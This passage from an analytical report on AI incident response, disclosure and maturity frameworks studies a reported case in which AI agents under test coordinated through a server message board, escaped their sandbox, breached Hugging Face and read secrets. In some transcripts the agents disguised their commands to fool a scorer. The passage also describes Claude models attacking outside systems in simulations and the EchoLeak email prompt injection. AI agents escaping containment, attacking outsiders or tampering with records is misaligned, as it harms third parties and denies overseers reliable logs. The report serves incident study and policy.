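This is good evidence that the model had picked up a habit, but it doesn't prove that the habit caused the July attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the main board had an exercise it couldn't solve, noticed other agents' activity on the server, and then realised that it could leave messages there. It didn't know that other agents had started a different board five hours earlier. A model with no such training might have hit on the same idea in the same situation. To find out, OpenAI could put a version of the model from before May into a sealed copy of the test and see whether it starts a message board too.

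Locking the weights was right whichever explanation is correct, since responders couldn't wait for an experiment. But the explanations call for different fixes. If the behaviour comes from the weights, OpenAI has to retrain or abandon the model. If the situation was enough to produce it, any sufficiently capable and persistent model may do the same, and OpenAI has to change its tests and sandboxes. It is working on both.

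Nelson and colleagues recommend checking a backup for signs of compromise before restoring from it. In software, those signs include altered files and malicious programs, but nobody has an equivalent check for a set of weights. Choosing an early enough version by date is also hard, because agents first wrote an unexpected file to the server on 20 April, and OpenAI found improvised message-passing in the training of several models. With GPT-4o in 2025, the company at least had an old version that users had been happy with. In July it could leave the model switched off, which would be much harder with a model that millions of people use.

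A customer such as the water utility has fewer options, because it can't lock away its supplier's weights or halt the training. It can cut off the agent's access, return the work to its staff, and refuse to reconnect the agent until the supplier explains what it changed.

### Investigating with records the agents could alter

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They could read the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. They couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't replay the situation to see what it would do. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, although they write that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

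The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule that out.

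The agents had also altered some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests of the technique, and a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its own graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with this finding unless the two reports describe different records or different attempts.

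The message archive may also be slightly unreliable, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had taken control of the server that held it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents are unlikely to have changed much, partly because they had little reason to.

None of this casts serious doubt on the main events, because Hugging Face's own investigation supports them. It matters more for what the agents intended, because outsiders can judge that only from the agents' messages and reasoning. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents tampered to fool the scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent trying to fool people could have used the same technique.

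Human intruders also delete logs, so security teams already know to keep a copy where the intruder can't reach it. An AI developer should do the same with its agents' transcripts, and have a model that wasn't involved in the incident help read them.

### Negligence or a missing category

Many security specialists saw little new in OpenAI's failures. IANS, a cybersecurity research firm, collects the views of three of its advisers in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). One of them, Jake Williams, argues that OpenAI clearly knew its agents were exploiting the package server and still didn't add enough monitoring to detect the next attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". Another, Jessica Hebenstreit, appreciated the openness of OpenAI's report but thought its details made the company look worse.

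OpenAI emphasises that the problem is new. It says that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising this behaviour may take specialists from several teams. It accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Each reading explains a different part of what happened. OpenAI's explanation is fairly convincing for 27 June. The security responders saw agents from an approved test doing something that resembled the test, and they saw no stolen data or outside intruder. A safety team might have recognised agents working around their restrictions as a warning sign, but OpenAI doesn't report that anyone consulted one. The agents' actions fit the formal definition of an incident in Nelson and colleagues' guidance, but the guidance's examples all involve an attacker, and people under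 time pressure probably think of examples first.

The excuse is much weaker by 5 July, because OpenAI had opened a security incident and knew that something had taken administrator control of a server. It did not need a new category to monitor that server closely after the rebuild, or to ask why the agents had tried to get out. Williams's criticism is therefore mostly fair, though "negligence" is a strong word for people who did much of the standard work in two days.

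The advisers also concede part of OpenAI's point. IANS recommends that companies define in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, with thresholds for activity such as scanning, unauthorised access and attempts to get around controls. This advice implies that companies' existing definitions are inadequate.

### What OpenAI changed

When OpenAI announced its reforms on 26 August, it was still developing many of them. It already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, and is adding a procedure for misalignment. The procedure will set severity levels, with a required response for each. Attempts to get around a restriction, unauthorised coordination between agents and breaches of another company's security may each trigger it. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part and who has the right to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve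 a restart.

Similar thresholds will apply during training. OpenAI may contain a behaviour immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run, depending on how severe it is.

OpenAI now also monitors the reasoning of its most advanced models during training runs and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

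This reverses the burden of proof used in June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The test should now stop unless someone can show that the alert is false. Under such a rule, the alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by about 12:33, or 13:03 if the notification had taken another half hour, before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

The rule will disrupt a lot of work if the monitor produces many alerts that staff can't resolve quickly. If it pages them 100 times a month and they can't rule out a tenth of the alerts in time, they will have to pause ten activities a month. Researchers whose work is paused may press for higher thresholds. OpenAI can tolerate some false alarms in internal tests, where a pause mostly causes delay. For a model that hospitals use, it would need something closer to O'Brien and colleagues' milder corrections and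 agreed fallbacks.

The published version of the rule also has a gap. On 27 June the responders found that the alert reflected real activity, and they apparently judged that activity acceptable. A rule about false alarms doesn't clearly cover that judgement. Much therefore depends on whether the new severity levels count scanning a network as an incident even when the agent's task is to hack something.

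OpenAI says that its current monitoring, if it had been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and had reached the internet three days before the break-in. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and it is easier to build a monitor that catches a known attack than one that catches a new one. A day's warning also would not have been enough by itself, since the June alert gave OpenAI two weeks and the breach still happened.

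## Reporting flaws and incidents to others

After OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic went back through its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, according to an article from the office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress. Another company's disclosure led Anthropic to look for incidents in tests it had run itself.

Security specialists have spent nearly 40 years building ways to warn others about flaws and incidents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere what AI security most needs. Sharing information about incidents ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies.

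### How one flaw reached strangers

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a patch before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many makers, an emergency response team can coordinate the disclosure. The first such team opened in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. It was based at the Software Engineering Institute, which was also developing the CMM.

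Everyone involved also needs to know they are discussing the same flaw, so MITRE has run a public catalogue since 1999, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), that gives each flaw a number.

In November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of programs use to keep logs. An attacker could send a specially written line of text, and a server that logged it would download and run the attacker's code. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2021-44228 and a severity score of 10 out of 10. The volunteers who maintain Log4j were still preparing a patch when a working attack appeared online on 9 December. They released version 2.15.0 the next day. That patch was incomplete, so the remaining flaw received its own identifier, and the volunteers released another version on 13 December.

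A technician at a water utility who had never heard of Chen could search the utility's computers for the affected versions, find one inside the billing program, install the supplier's update and check the new version number. Emergency response teams spread the warning across countries. Information-sharing centres like WaterISAC can add industry-specific details, such as which pump controllers contain the component. Their members can also tell each other privately about attacks they would not want to announce.

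All of this works because the flaw is the same in every copy of version 2.14.1, wherever it runs.

### A specimen record for a behavioural failure

A behavioural failure can get a CVE number if an attacker could use it to steal something. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that could read its user's email. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. But the public notices left out the details that would explain why Copilot followed the instructions, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the fix dealt with the cause or only with one way of exploiting it.

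A record is harder to write for a failure with no attacker. The table compares the Log4j record with a possible record for the Claude models that attacked real systems during security exercises.

| Field | Log4j flaw | Claude's attacks during security exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2021-44228 | No CVE number, though the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) numbers some model behaviours in a similar way |
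| What goes wrong | A server runs an attacker's code | The model attacks a real system outside the exercise |
| Affected versions | 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1 | Mythos 5, and less often Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulation |
| Conditions | The server logs text written by an attacker | An exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it is real |
| Frequency | Nearly every time | About 80% of simulated runs for Mythos 5 and 30% for the newer two; unknown elsewhere |
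| Severity | 10 out of 10 | No agreed scale |
| Cause | A feature that fetched code from addresses in logged text | Unknown |
| Fix | Install the new version | None known to be complete; blocking internet access limits the harm |
| How to check the fix | Look at the version number | Rerun the simulation on each new version |
| Other products affected | Any program containing the component | Possibly OpenAI's models, which also attacked outsiders during exercises they couldn't solve |

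Several fields can be filled only because Anthropic built a simulation and published the results. A yes or no is not enough for the "affected versions" field, because Mythos 5.1 is much better than Mythos 5 but few people would call it fixed. The record should give the exact version, its failure rate and the number of runs behind that rate.

A later tester could check a record of a common failure with few runs. In 20 runs, a model with an 80% failure rate would be expected to fail 16 times and one with a 30% rate six times, so the tester would rarely confuse the two. An outsider would find it almost impossible to check a record of a one-in-a-million failure. Retraining could also bring back either kind of failure after it was fixed, so nobody could safely mark either record as closed.

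Flaws are also hard to catalogue when their cause is unknown. The CVE catalogue generally gives separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently. Without knowing why Claude and OpenAI's models attacked outsiders, nobody can say whether they share one flaw or have two that look alike. Developers need to know when they share a flaw. Google, for example, released models with a weakness that OpenAI had already fixed.

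Even with these gaps, the record would be useful to a customer. Without knowing the cause, a utility could still avoid giving agents impossible tasks and open internet access at the same time.

### What the existing databases record

Public AI databases mostly record events rather than flaws. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* covers the break-in at Hugging Face and links to 12 press articles, company statements and other reports. It gives a date, a short description, a timeline, and the organisations allegedly responsible and harmed. Its list of AI systems involved includes Hugging Face's own servers, which were the target.

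The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news automatically. One of its entries, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases. But the monitor helpfully separates an "incident", which led to harm, from a "hazard", which plausibly could have, so it can also record failures that happened to hurt nobody.

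These databases can show which kinds of event are making the news. But Ezell and colleagues point out that they lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that would help identify a cause.

METR has a collection closer to what an information-sharing centre would hold. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that these came from published documents, METR's own tests, and private reports from companies. Companies will apparently share some failures with a group they trust, although outsiders can't tell how many they withhold.

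### Reports from outsiders

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders should be able to report flaws in general-purpose AI, much as Chen reported the one in Log4j. It proposes a standard report form, with fields such as the system version, the policy the behaviour breaks and how common the behaviour is. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaw, not only security ones, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw.

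This proposal borrows the most useful parts of the security system and lets people report a failure before anyone knows its cause. It suits failures that an outsider can reproduce, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. It would not have helped with the model that attacked Hugging Face, because almost nobody outside OpenAI had access to that model.

### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues start from the methods of accident investigators in fields such as aviation. They divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups: how developers built the agent, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it handled its task. If the utility's complaints agent emailed out the whole customer file, the supplier might have rewarded quick answers in training, the database might have returned too many records, or the agent might have misread the query. Investigators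 would need different evidence to check each explanation.

They therefore recommend two levels of disclosure. An incident report would give the exact version of the model and system, list the tools the agent could use, and include logs with sensitive details removed. The developer would keep the complete logs, the model's written reasoning and a record of every change to its training, and show them to investigators on request. However, the logs may no longer exist when investigators ask for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies stored nothing.

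METR went further on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. It wants the investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

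To investigate an incident, METR asks to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, and to get complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened. It also wants to interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, investigators could also have a model trained without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

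The investigation that OpenAI allowed in the following weeks fell well short of this. According to their summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026), Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model, and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. So they could say a good deal about what the agents were trying to do, but much less about how training had produced those aims.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned. Researchers who have looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. A first report should therefore describe what the model did and leave the cause blank.

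METR's proposal also depends on the company's consent. Common Dreams quotes the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena as saying that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face case. They want a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both require some developers to report incidents. The California column below is based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law. The EU deadlines given in days come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act.

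| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | "Without undue delay"; 15 days for most serious harm |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths |
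| Content | Date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally | Chain of events and causes, as far as possible |
| Failures that caused no harm | Only some cases of deception | Generally not |

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law applies that term only to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

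The other kind requires no harm. It covers a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

According to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already argued in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that it might not. They thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and that it would be even harder to show that catastrophic risk had increased. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues described agents disguising their commands to fool a scorer. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main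 complaint: a regulator would have needed the results of an investigation to know whether OpenAI had to send it a short report.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same definition of an incident. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) adds that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or incidents. OpenAI published far more than it had to, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

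SB 53 gives the state another way to learn about failures that hurt nobody. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries could mention such failures, but the law doesn't require them to.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. One death is enough, and a large leak of personal data might count even if nobody lost money. A test failure that affected nobody would not count. The attack on Hugging Face arguably would count because it was a serious cybersecurity breach, but the duty to report applies to models that a company puts on the EU market,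 so it is unclear whether it covers a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Neither law would require a report if the utility's agent attached the wrong file and the email program blocked the message. Few governments would want millions of such reports, but a developer could reasonably report the total number of such incidents and the rate for each version of its model. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

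### Lawsuits, secrets and copycats

Companies' lawyers may advise against reporting because a report can become evidence. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's account of when it learned of the attack to argue that the company's monitoring had "alarming gaps". If OpenAI had disclosed less, the state might have had less evidence for its case.

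Cybersecurity laws and policies protect the act of reporting, not the conduct behind it. A 2015 US law shielded companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats, although Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025. Many software makers promise not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure rules, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research as hacking. Similar protection for AI reports would encourage honesty without excusing careless testing. Mandatory reporting also helps because, as Arnold and Llerena note, voluntary reporting draws the most scrutiny to the most open companies.

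Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to reporting for AI than for ordinary software. A CVE record can be useful without any of the maker's code, but investigators of a behavioural failure may need the training data and the model's reasoning, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Security teams usually handle this by giving different people different amounts of detail. California's SB 53 takes this approach by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can submit these reports. Outside investigations could reasonably follow OpenAI's arrangement with Wijk and colleagues, who disclosed whenever OpenAI removed something important from their report.

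Publishing a flaw could also teach people how to exploit it. Criminals rushed to use the Log4j flaw once the details were public. But security researchers argue that attackers often find flaws anyway, and that defenders can't protect themselves against a flaw they haven't heard of. The usual compromise is to keep the details private until a patch is ready or a deadline passes, so that the maker can't delay forever.

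A behavioural failure may never have a complete patch, so the end of the secrecy period has to depend on something else, such as whether customers have a system-level safeguard they can use. How much to publish should also depend on the failure. A prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon should stay private. Announcing that an agent attaches the wrong file once in every 5,000 billing queries is much less dangerous, because a criminal can do little with that fact.

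Publishing the exact test is risky even if no criminal uses it, because the test may end up in the training data of later models. Those models could then learn to pass it without improving elsewhere. Developers could instead publish the conditions and the failure rate, and share the test itself only with other developers and trusted investigators.

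## Maturity models written for AI

A company can report only the failures it has recorded, and most companies seem to record very few. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites 2022 figures showing that 76% of large companies reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or similar activity for AI. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% keeping a log of incidents.

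Maturity models for AI are one way to close this gap, and companies have many to choose from. The Software Engineering Institute, which produced the original CMM, reviewed more than 100 earlier efforts before it released its own AI model in 2026. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework*, the main weaknesses were a lack of measurable criteria, limited ability to adapt to rapid advances in AI, and inconsistent definitions of practices. The institute and its partner, the consulting firm Accenture, had an incentive to find weaknesses because they were about to offer a replacement. Their model is mostly about getting value from AI, with risk and governance as one of eight dimensions. According to the trade publication Verdict, it still grades how consistently a company establishes, manages and sustains its practices.

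### Three ways to adapt security frameworks

In 2023, Ee and colleagues proposed three ways for AI developers to adapt what security teams already use. The table applies them to the water utility's complaints agent.

| Approach | What the organisation lists | Example for the complaints agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Essential activities, and the outcome each should achieve | Someone monitors the agent and can switch it off | Hard to set priorities or to tell which threats the list covers |
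| Lifecycle | Safety work at each stage, from design to daily use | Before choosing an AI model, decide whether the agent needs bank details | Can omit activities that span every stage |
| Threat-based | Methods that attackers use | Test whether hidden instructions in a complaint can take over the agent | Covers only adversaries |

Ee and colleagues recommend starting with the functional approach, because the US standards agency NIST had already published much of the material in its AI Risk Management Framework. They want developers to use all three approaches eventually, since each has different gaps. The threat-based approach is the least useful for failures that happen without an attacker.

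They also applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found too little in the commitments about building a culture of risk management, basing release decisions on the results of risk assessments, and monitoring and responding to incidents after release. Later events support this list. The GPT-4o update exposed a weak release decision at OpenAI, and the attack on Hugging Face exposed weak incident response.

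Another of their ideas, which comes from nuclear power, is that layers of protection should be independent, so that one event can't defeat them all. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off external power, and the tsunami that followed disabled both the emergency generators and several backup batteries. This idea is harder to turn into a grade, because a utility whose agent, monitor and filter all run on the same AI model could get credit for three practices while having something closer to one layer of protection.

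### What the four main models grade

Dotan and colleagues built their maturity model on NIST's framework, which divides the work into mapping, measuring and managing risks, and governing the whole effort. Their questionnaire has 60 statements in nine topics. Evaluators score each statement or topic from 1 to 5 and must give their evidence, such as a company document or their own knowledge of how staff work.

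Unlike Watts Humphrey, who devised the CMM, Dotan and colleagues don't assume that every organisation should improve in the same order. A start-up may handle risks before anyone writes a policy, while a large company may write the policy first. Their model also averages the scores for each part of NIST's framework, which can show when a company is strong on governance but weak everywhere else, and so may have policies that nobody follows.

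OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, adapted its AI Maturity Assessment from an earlier model for secure software. The security company Tripwire says the assessment covers eight domains, including data management, design, verification and operations, each with three levels that range from ad hoc awareness to continuously improved processes. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA*, each domain has two streams, one for creating and promoting practices and the other for measuring and improving them. A company can fill in a short questionnaire or undergo a detailed audit. Tripwire warns that tools for testing bias or explaining an AI model's outputs are still limited, so an assessment may remain theoretical.

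The Cloud Security Alliance released its AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM) in May 2026. It has twelve categories and five levels, and the lowest level has no requirements. From level 2 upwards, each category has one to three objectives per level, and a companion document lists the evidence an assessor should check, such as logs, system settings and training records. The objectives are indicators of a level rather than a complete list of protections. The alliance says the AISMM grades a company's security programme and can't be used to establish whether a particular AI project is secure. It also advises companies not to aim for level 5 in every category, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk very little.

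CMMI AIM descends directly from Humphrey's work. The CMMI Institute, part of the professional association ISACA, launched it in June 2026. According to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), it adds AI guidance to all 31 practice areas of the existing model and to nearly half of the individual practices. Trained appraisers can then assess a company in up to eight domains.

One of those domains is safety, which deals with the likelihood and severity of harm from AI, but it is optional. ISACA's *CMMI AIM Provides Path for Responsible AI Integration* lists the required domains as data, security, and either development or services (or both). A company can therefore reach the highest level without having its safety work appraised.

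That appears to have happened in the pilot. CMMI Institute's *Infosys Drives Global AI Innovation, Quality and Governance with CMMI AIM* (2026) reports that Infosys, a large Indian technology company, reached level 5 for development, security and data. It beat its target for testing productivity by more than 22% and beat its target for defects that escape testing. One of its healthcare clients halved the time it took to resolve support tickets. These are useful business results, but they don't show how often an AI system at Infosys did something it shouldn't have.

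The other pilot participants were IBM Consulting and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC), according to ISACA. The pilot was not an independent test, because IBM sponsored the group that wrote the new material and Infosys contributed to both the material and the assessment method. ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026* describes the pilot as validating that appraisers can apply the model consistently across industries, but gives no figures for how often two appraisers agreed. Those figures would be useful because many experts did badly when Schmitz and colleagues tested them on security controls.

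### Practices, measurements and results

"We have named a manager responsible for the complaints agent" describes the organisation, while "The agent sends the wrong file less than once in 100,000 replies" describes the agent's behaviour. "We monitor the agent's replies" falls in between, because it shows that someone checks the replies but not what they find.

| Maturity model | About the organisation | Closest to the AI model's behaviour | Behavioural result required |
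|---|---|---|---|
| NIST-based questionnaire | Roles, training, written plans, tracking of incidents | Measuring risks and showing that a system meets the company's standards | None fixed; the company sets the standards |
| OWASP assessment | Policy, education, data management | Testing, validation and monitoring | None in Tripwire's description |
| AISMM | Approval bodies, lists of AI systems, access rules, incident plans | Monitoring outputs and agents' actions | None for any single AI project |
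| CMMI AIM | Governance, staff skills, data quality, suppliers | Performance measures and, optionally, safety | None fixed in the published summary; the company sets its objectives |

None of the four models appears to set a maximum failure rate for an AI system. CMMI AIM may be the easiest to extend with such a limit, since companies at its higher levels already use measurements to manage their work. A company could choose to measure its agent's error rate, but it could instead choose the time taken to close a support ticket, as in the Infosys case.

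Eight statements in the NIST-based questionnaire say that a system meets the company's standards, for instance on privacy, bias or security. But evaluators score even these by how thoroughly and regularly the company does the related work and how many kinds of people it consults. The score doesn't include the system's error rate.

Dotan and colleagues deliberately let each organisation decide how to measure qualities such as fairness, because they think what counts as fair depends heavily on the setting. They admit that a company could therefore score well and still cause a lot of harm, but reply that companies can also game direct measures of harm. A company could indeed pick an easy test. But an outsider can rerun a test, and it is much harder to check whether a committee's discussion of risk was sincere.

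### Scoring the water utility

For example, an evaluator using the NIST-based scoring rule might score the utility on the topic "We monitor and resolve issues as they arise", which covers nine statements. The evaluator rates each of three things as low (1 point), medium (2) or high (3).

| What the evaluator rates | What the evaluator finds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The utility does eight of the nine things listed but doesn't track incidents at its supplier | High (3) |
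| Robustness | Trained staff follow a written weekly routine, but senior managers never see the results and nobody changes the checks when the supplier updates the AI model | Medium (2) |
| Diversity of input | Customers and staff can report problems, but the utility consults no outside groups | Medium (2) |

The utility's total is 7 points, which gives it a score of 3. Three points give a score of 1, four or five a 2, six or seven a 3, eight a 4, and nine a 5.

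The utility now invites two consumer groups to review its monitoring, which raises its rating for diversity of input to high and its score to 4. The groups may well notice something useful, but the score rises even if they don't.

A month later, the supplier retrains the AI model. The agent used to attach the wrong file once in every 5,000 billing queries, and now does so once in every 500. At 1,000 queries a day, that is two disclosures a day instead of about six a month. The utility still scores 4 because its staff monitor the agent as they did before, although they will find out about the increase quickly if their monitoring is good.

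A score can depend as much on the choice of evidence as on the scoring rule. Dotan and colleagues scored OpenAI and the language-learning company Duolingo on how well they measure risk, using one public document from each. OpenAI got a 1 for a page of about 1,200 words from April 2023, and Duolingo got a 3 for an 18-page standard for its English test. Later that year, OpenAI published a detailed 27-page plan for catastrophic risks, in which Dotan and colleagues saw much better practice, but only for that kind of risk. They expect evaluators to differ widely and consider the written reasons for a score more useful than the number.

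### What 1,000 companies reported about themselves

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) applied a maturity model to far more companies. Researchers from Stanford and Accenture surveyed 1,000 organisations in about 20 industries and 19 regions in February and March 2024. They accepted answers only from top executives who knew about their company's AI decisions, and excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million.

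The survey scores two kinds of maturity separately, which is better than giving a single grade. Organisational maturity covers areas such as governance, risk assessment and monitoring. Operational maturity covers safeguards on the AI systems themselves, such as red teaming or measures against bias. A company gets 100 points for each relevant safeguard that is fully in operation and nothing for one that is only partly in place. The company's average score determines its level, with 50 points meaning level 3 and 80 meaning level 4.

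Reuel and colleagues found that companies had made significant progress towards responsible AI but had not carried out everything they had planned. This fits the earlier finding that many companies made commitments but few kept an incident log. However, the executives were describing their own companies, and nobody checked their answers against how the companies' AI systems behaved.

The scoring can also favour companies that recognise fewer risks, because the survey asked only about safeguards for risks that the executive had already called relevant. Suppose one executive recognises four risks, for which the survey lists 20 safeguards, and the company has ten of these in full operation. It scores 50 and reaches level 3. An executive at a similar company recognises only two of those risks, for which the survey lists ten safeguards, and the company has eight in full operation. That company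 scores 80 and reaches level 4, although it has fewer safeguards and is ignoring two risks.

### Would the listed practices have caught two known failures?

OpenAI has described two failures in enough detail to test these maturity models on. In April 2025, it released the GPT-4o update without testing it for sycophancy. On 27 June 2026, its on-call staff let a test continue after the agents in the test had scanned the company's network, and what the staff had learned did not reach the people who handled the next incident. The table gives the author's own analysis, not a published finding, of whether practices from the NIST-based questionnaire and the AISMM would have helped if OpenAI had fully met them.

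| Practice | Source | Missed escalation, June 2026 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document roles and lines of communication for AI risk | NIST-based | Probably, if the document covered agents that get around restrictions | Probably not; the testers' concerns had already reached the people deciding |
| Show before release that the system meets the company's standards | NIST-based | No; OpenAI never meant to release this AI model | Yes, if every standard had a test |
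| Review regularly what the company's measurements leave out | NIST-based | Perhaps | Probably; researchers were already discussing sycophancy |
| Monitor behaviour after release | NIST-based | Doesn't apply before release | Too late to prevent it, though it helps to limit the harm |
| Isolate AI systems to limit the damage they can do | AISMM | Would have limited the harm, if the isolation had held | No |
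| Prepare incident plans specific to AI | AISMM | Doubtful | No |
| Keep a fixed version of the AI model | AISMM | No | Only for customers who could stay on the old version |

It is doubtful that the incident plans would have helped OpenAI's staff. The AISMM's examples are prompt injection, a compromised agent, abuse of an AI model, and data theft through AI systems, most of which suggest an attacker. The staff were looking at an approved hacking test, so they might not have thought of using a plan for a compromised agent.

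The NIST-based questionnaire applies its monitoring statements only once a system is in use. This makes sense for a bank's chatbot but not for an AI agent that can cause harm during a test.

Whether the practice would have caught the GPT-4o fault also depends on what "fully met" means. If it means the company has actually shown that its system meets every one of its standards, the practice would have caught the fault almost by definition. But an assessor would have judged OpenAI's activities, and the company could have pointed to automated tests, expert testers and a user trial. It also collected feedback from users, as another statement on the questionnaire requires, and training on that feedback apparently helped to cause the fault.

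Two requirements that are more specific would probably have done better. One is a release test for every behaviour that the company's own rules forbid. The other is a stricter version of OpenAI's new pause rule, under which staff would have to stop an activity after a serious alert unless they could show that it was harmless. A maturity model could include either one, and an assessor could check it. But it is easy to write good requirements for failures that have already happened, and two cases from one company can't show how many other failures the existing practices prevent.

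### The same level with a stronger AI model

A maturity level describes the organisation, but the danger also depends on what the AI model can do. If the AI model becomes more capable and the organisation doesn't change, the organisation's protection can weaken while its maturity level stays the same. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that agents attempt | 100 | 400 |
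| Share that the company stops | 90% | 80% |
| Average damage from each action it doesn't stop | $10,000 | $50,000 |
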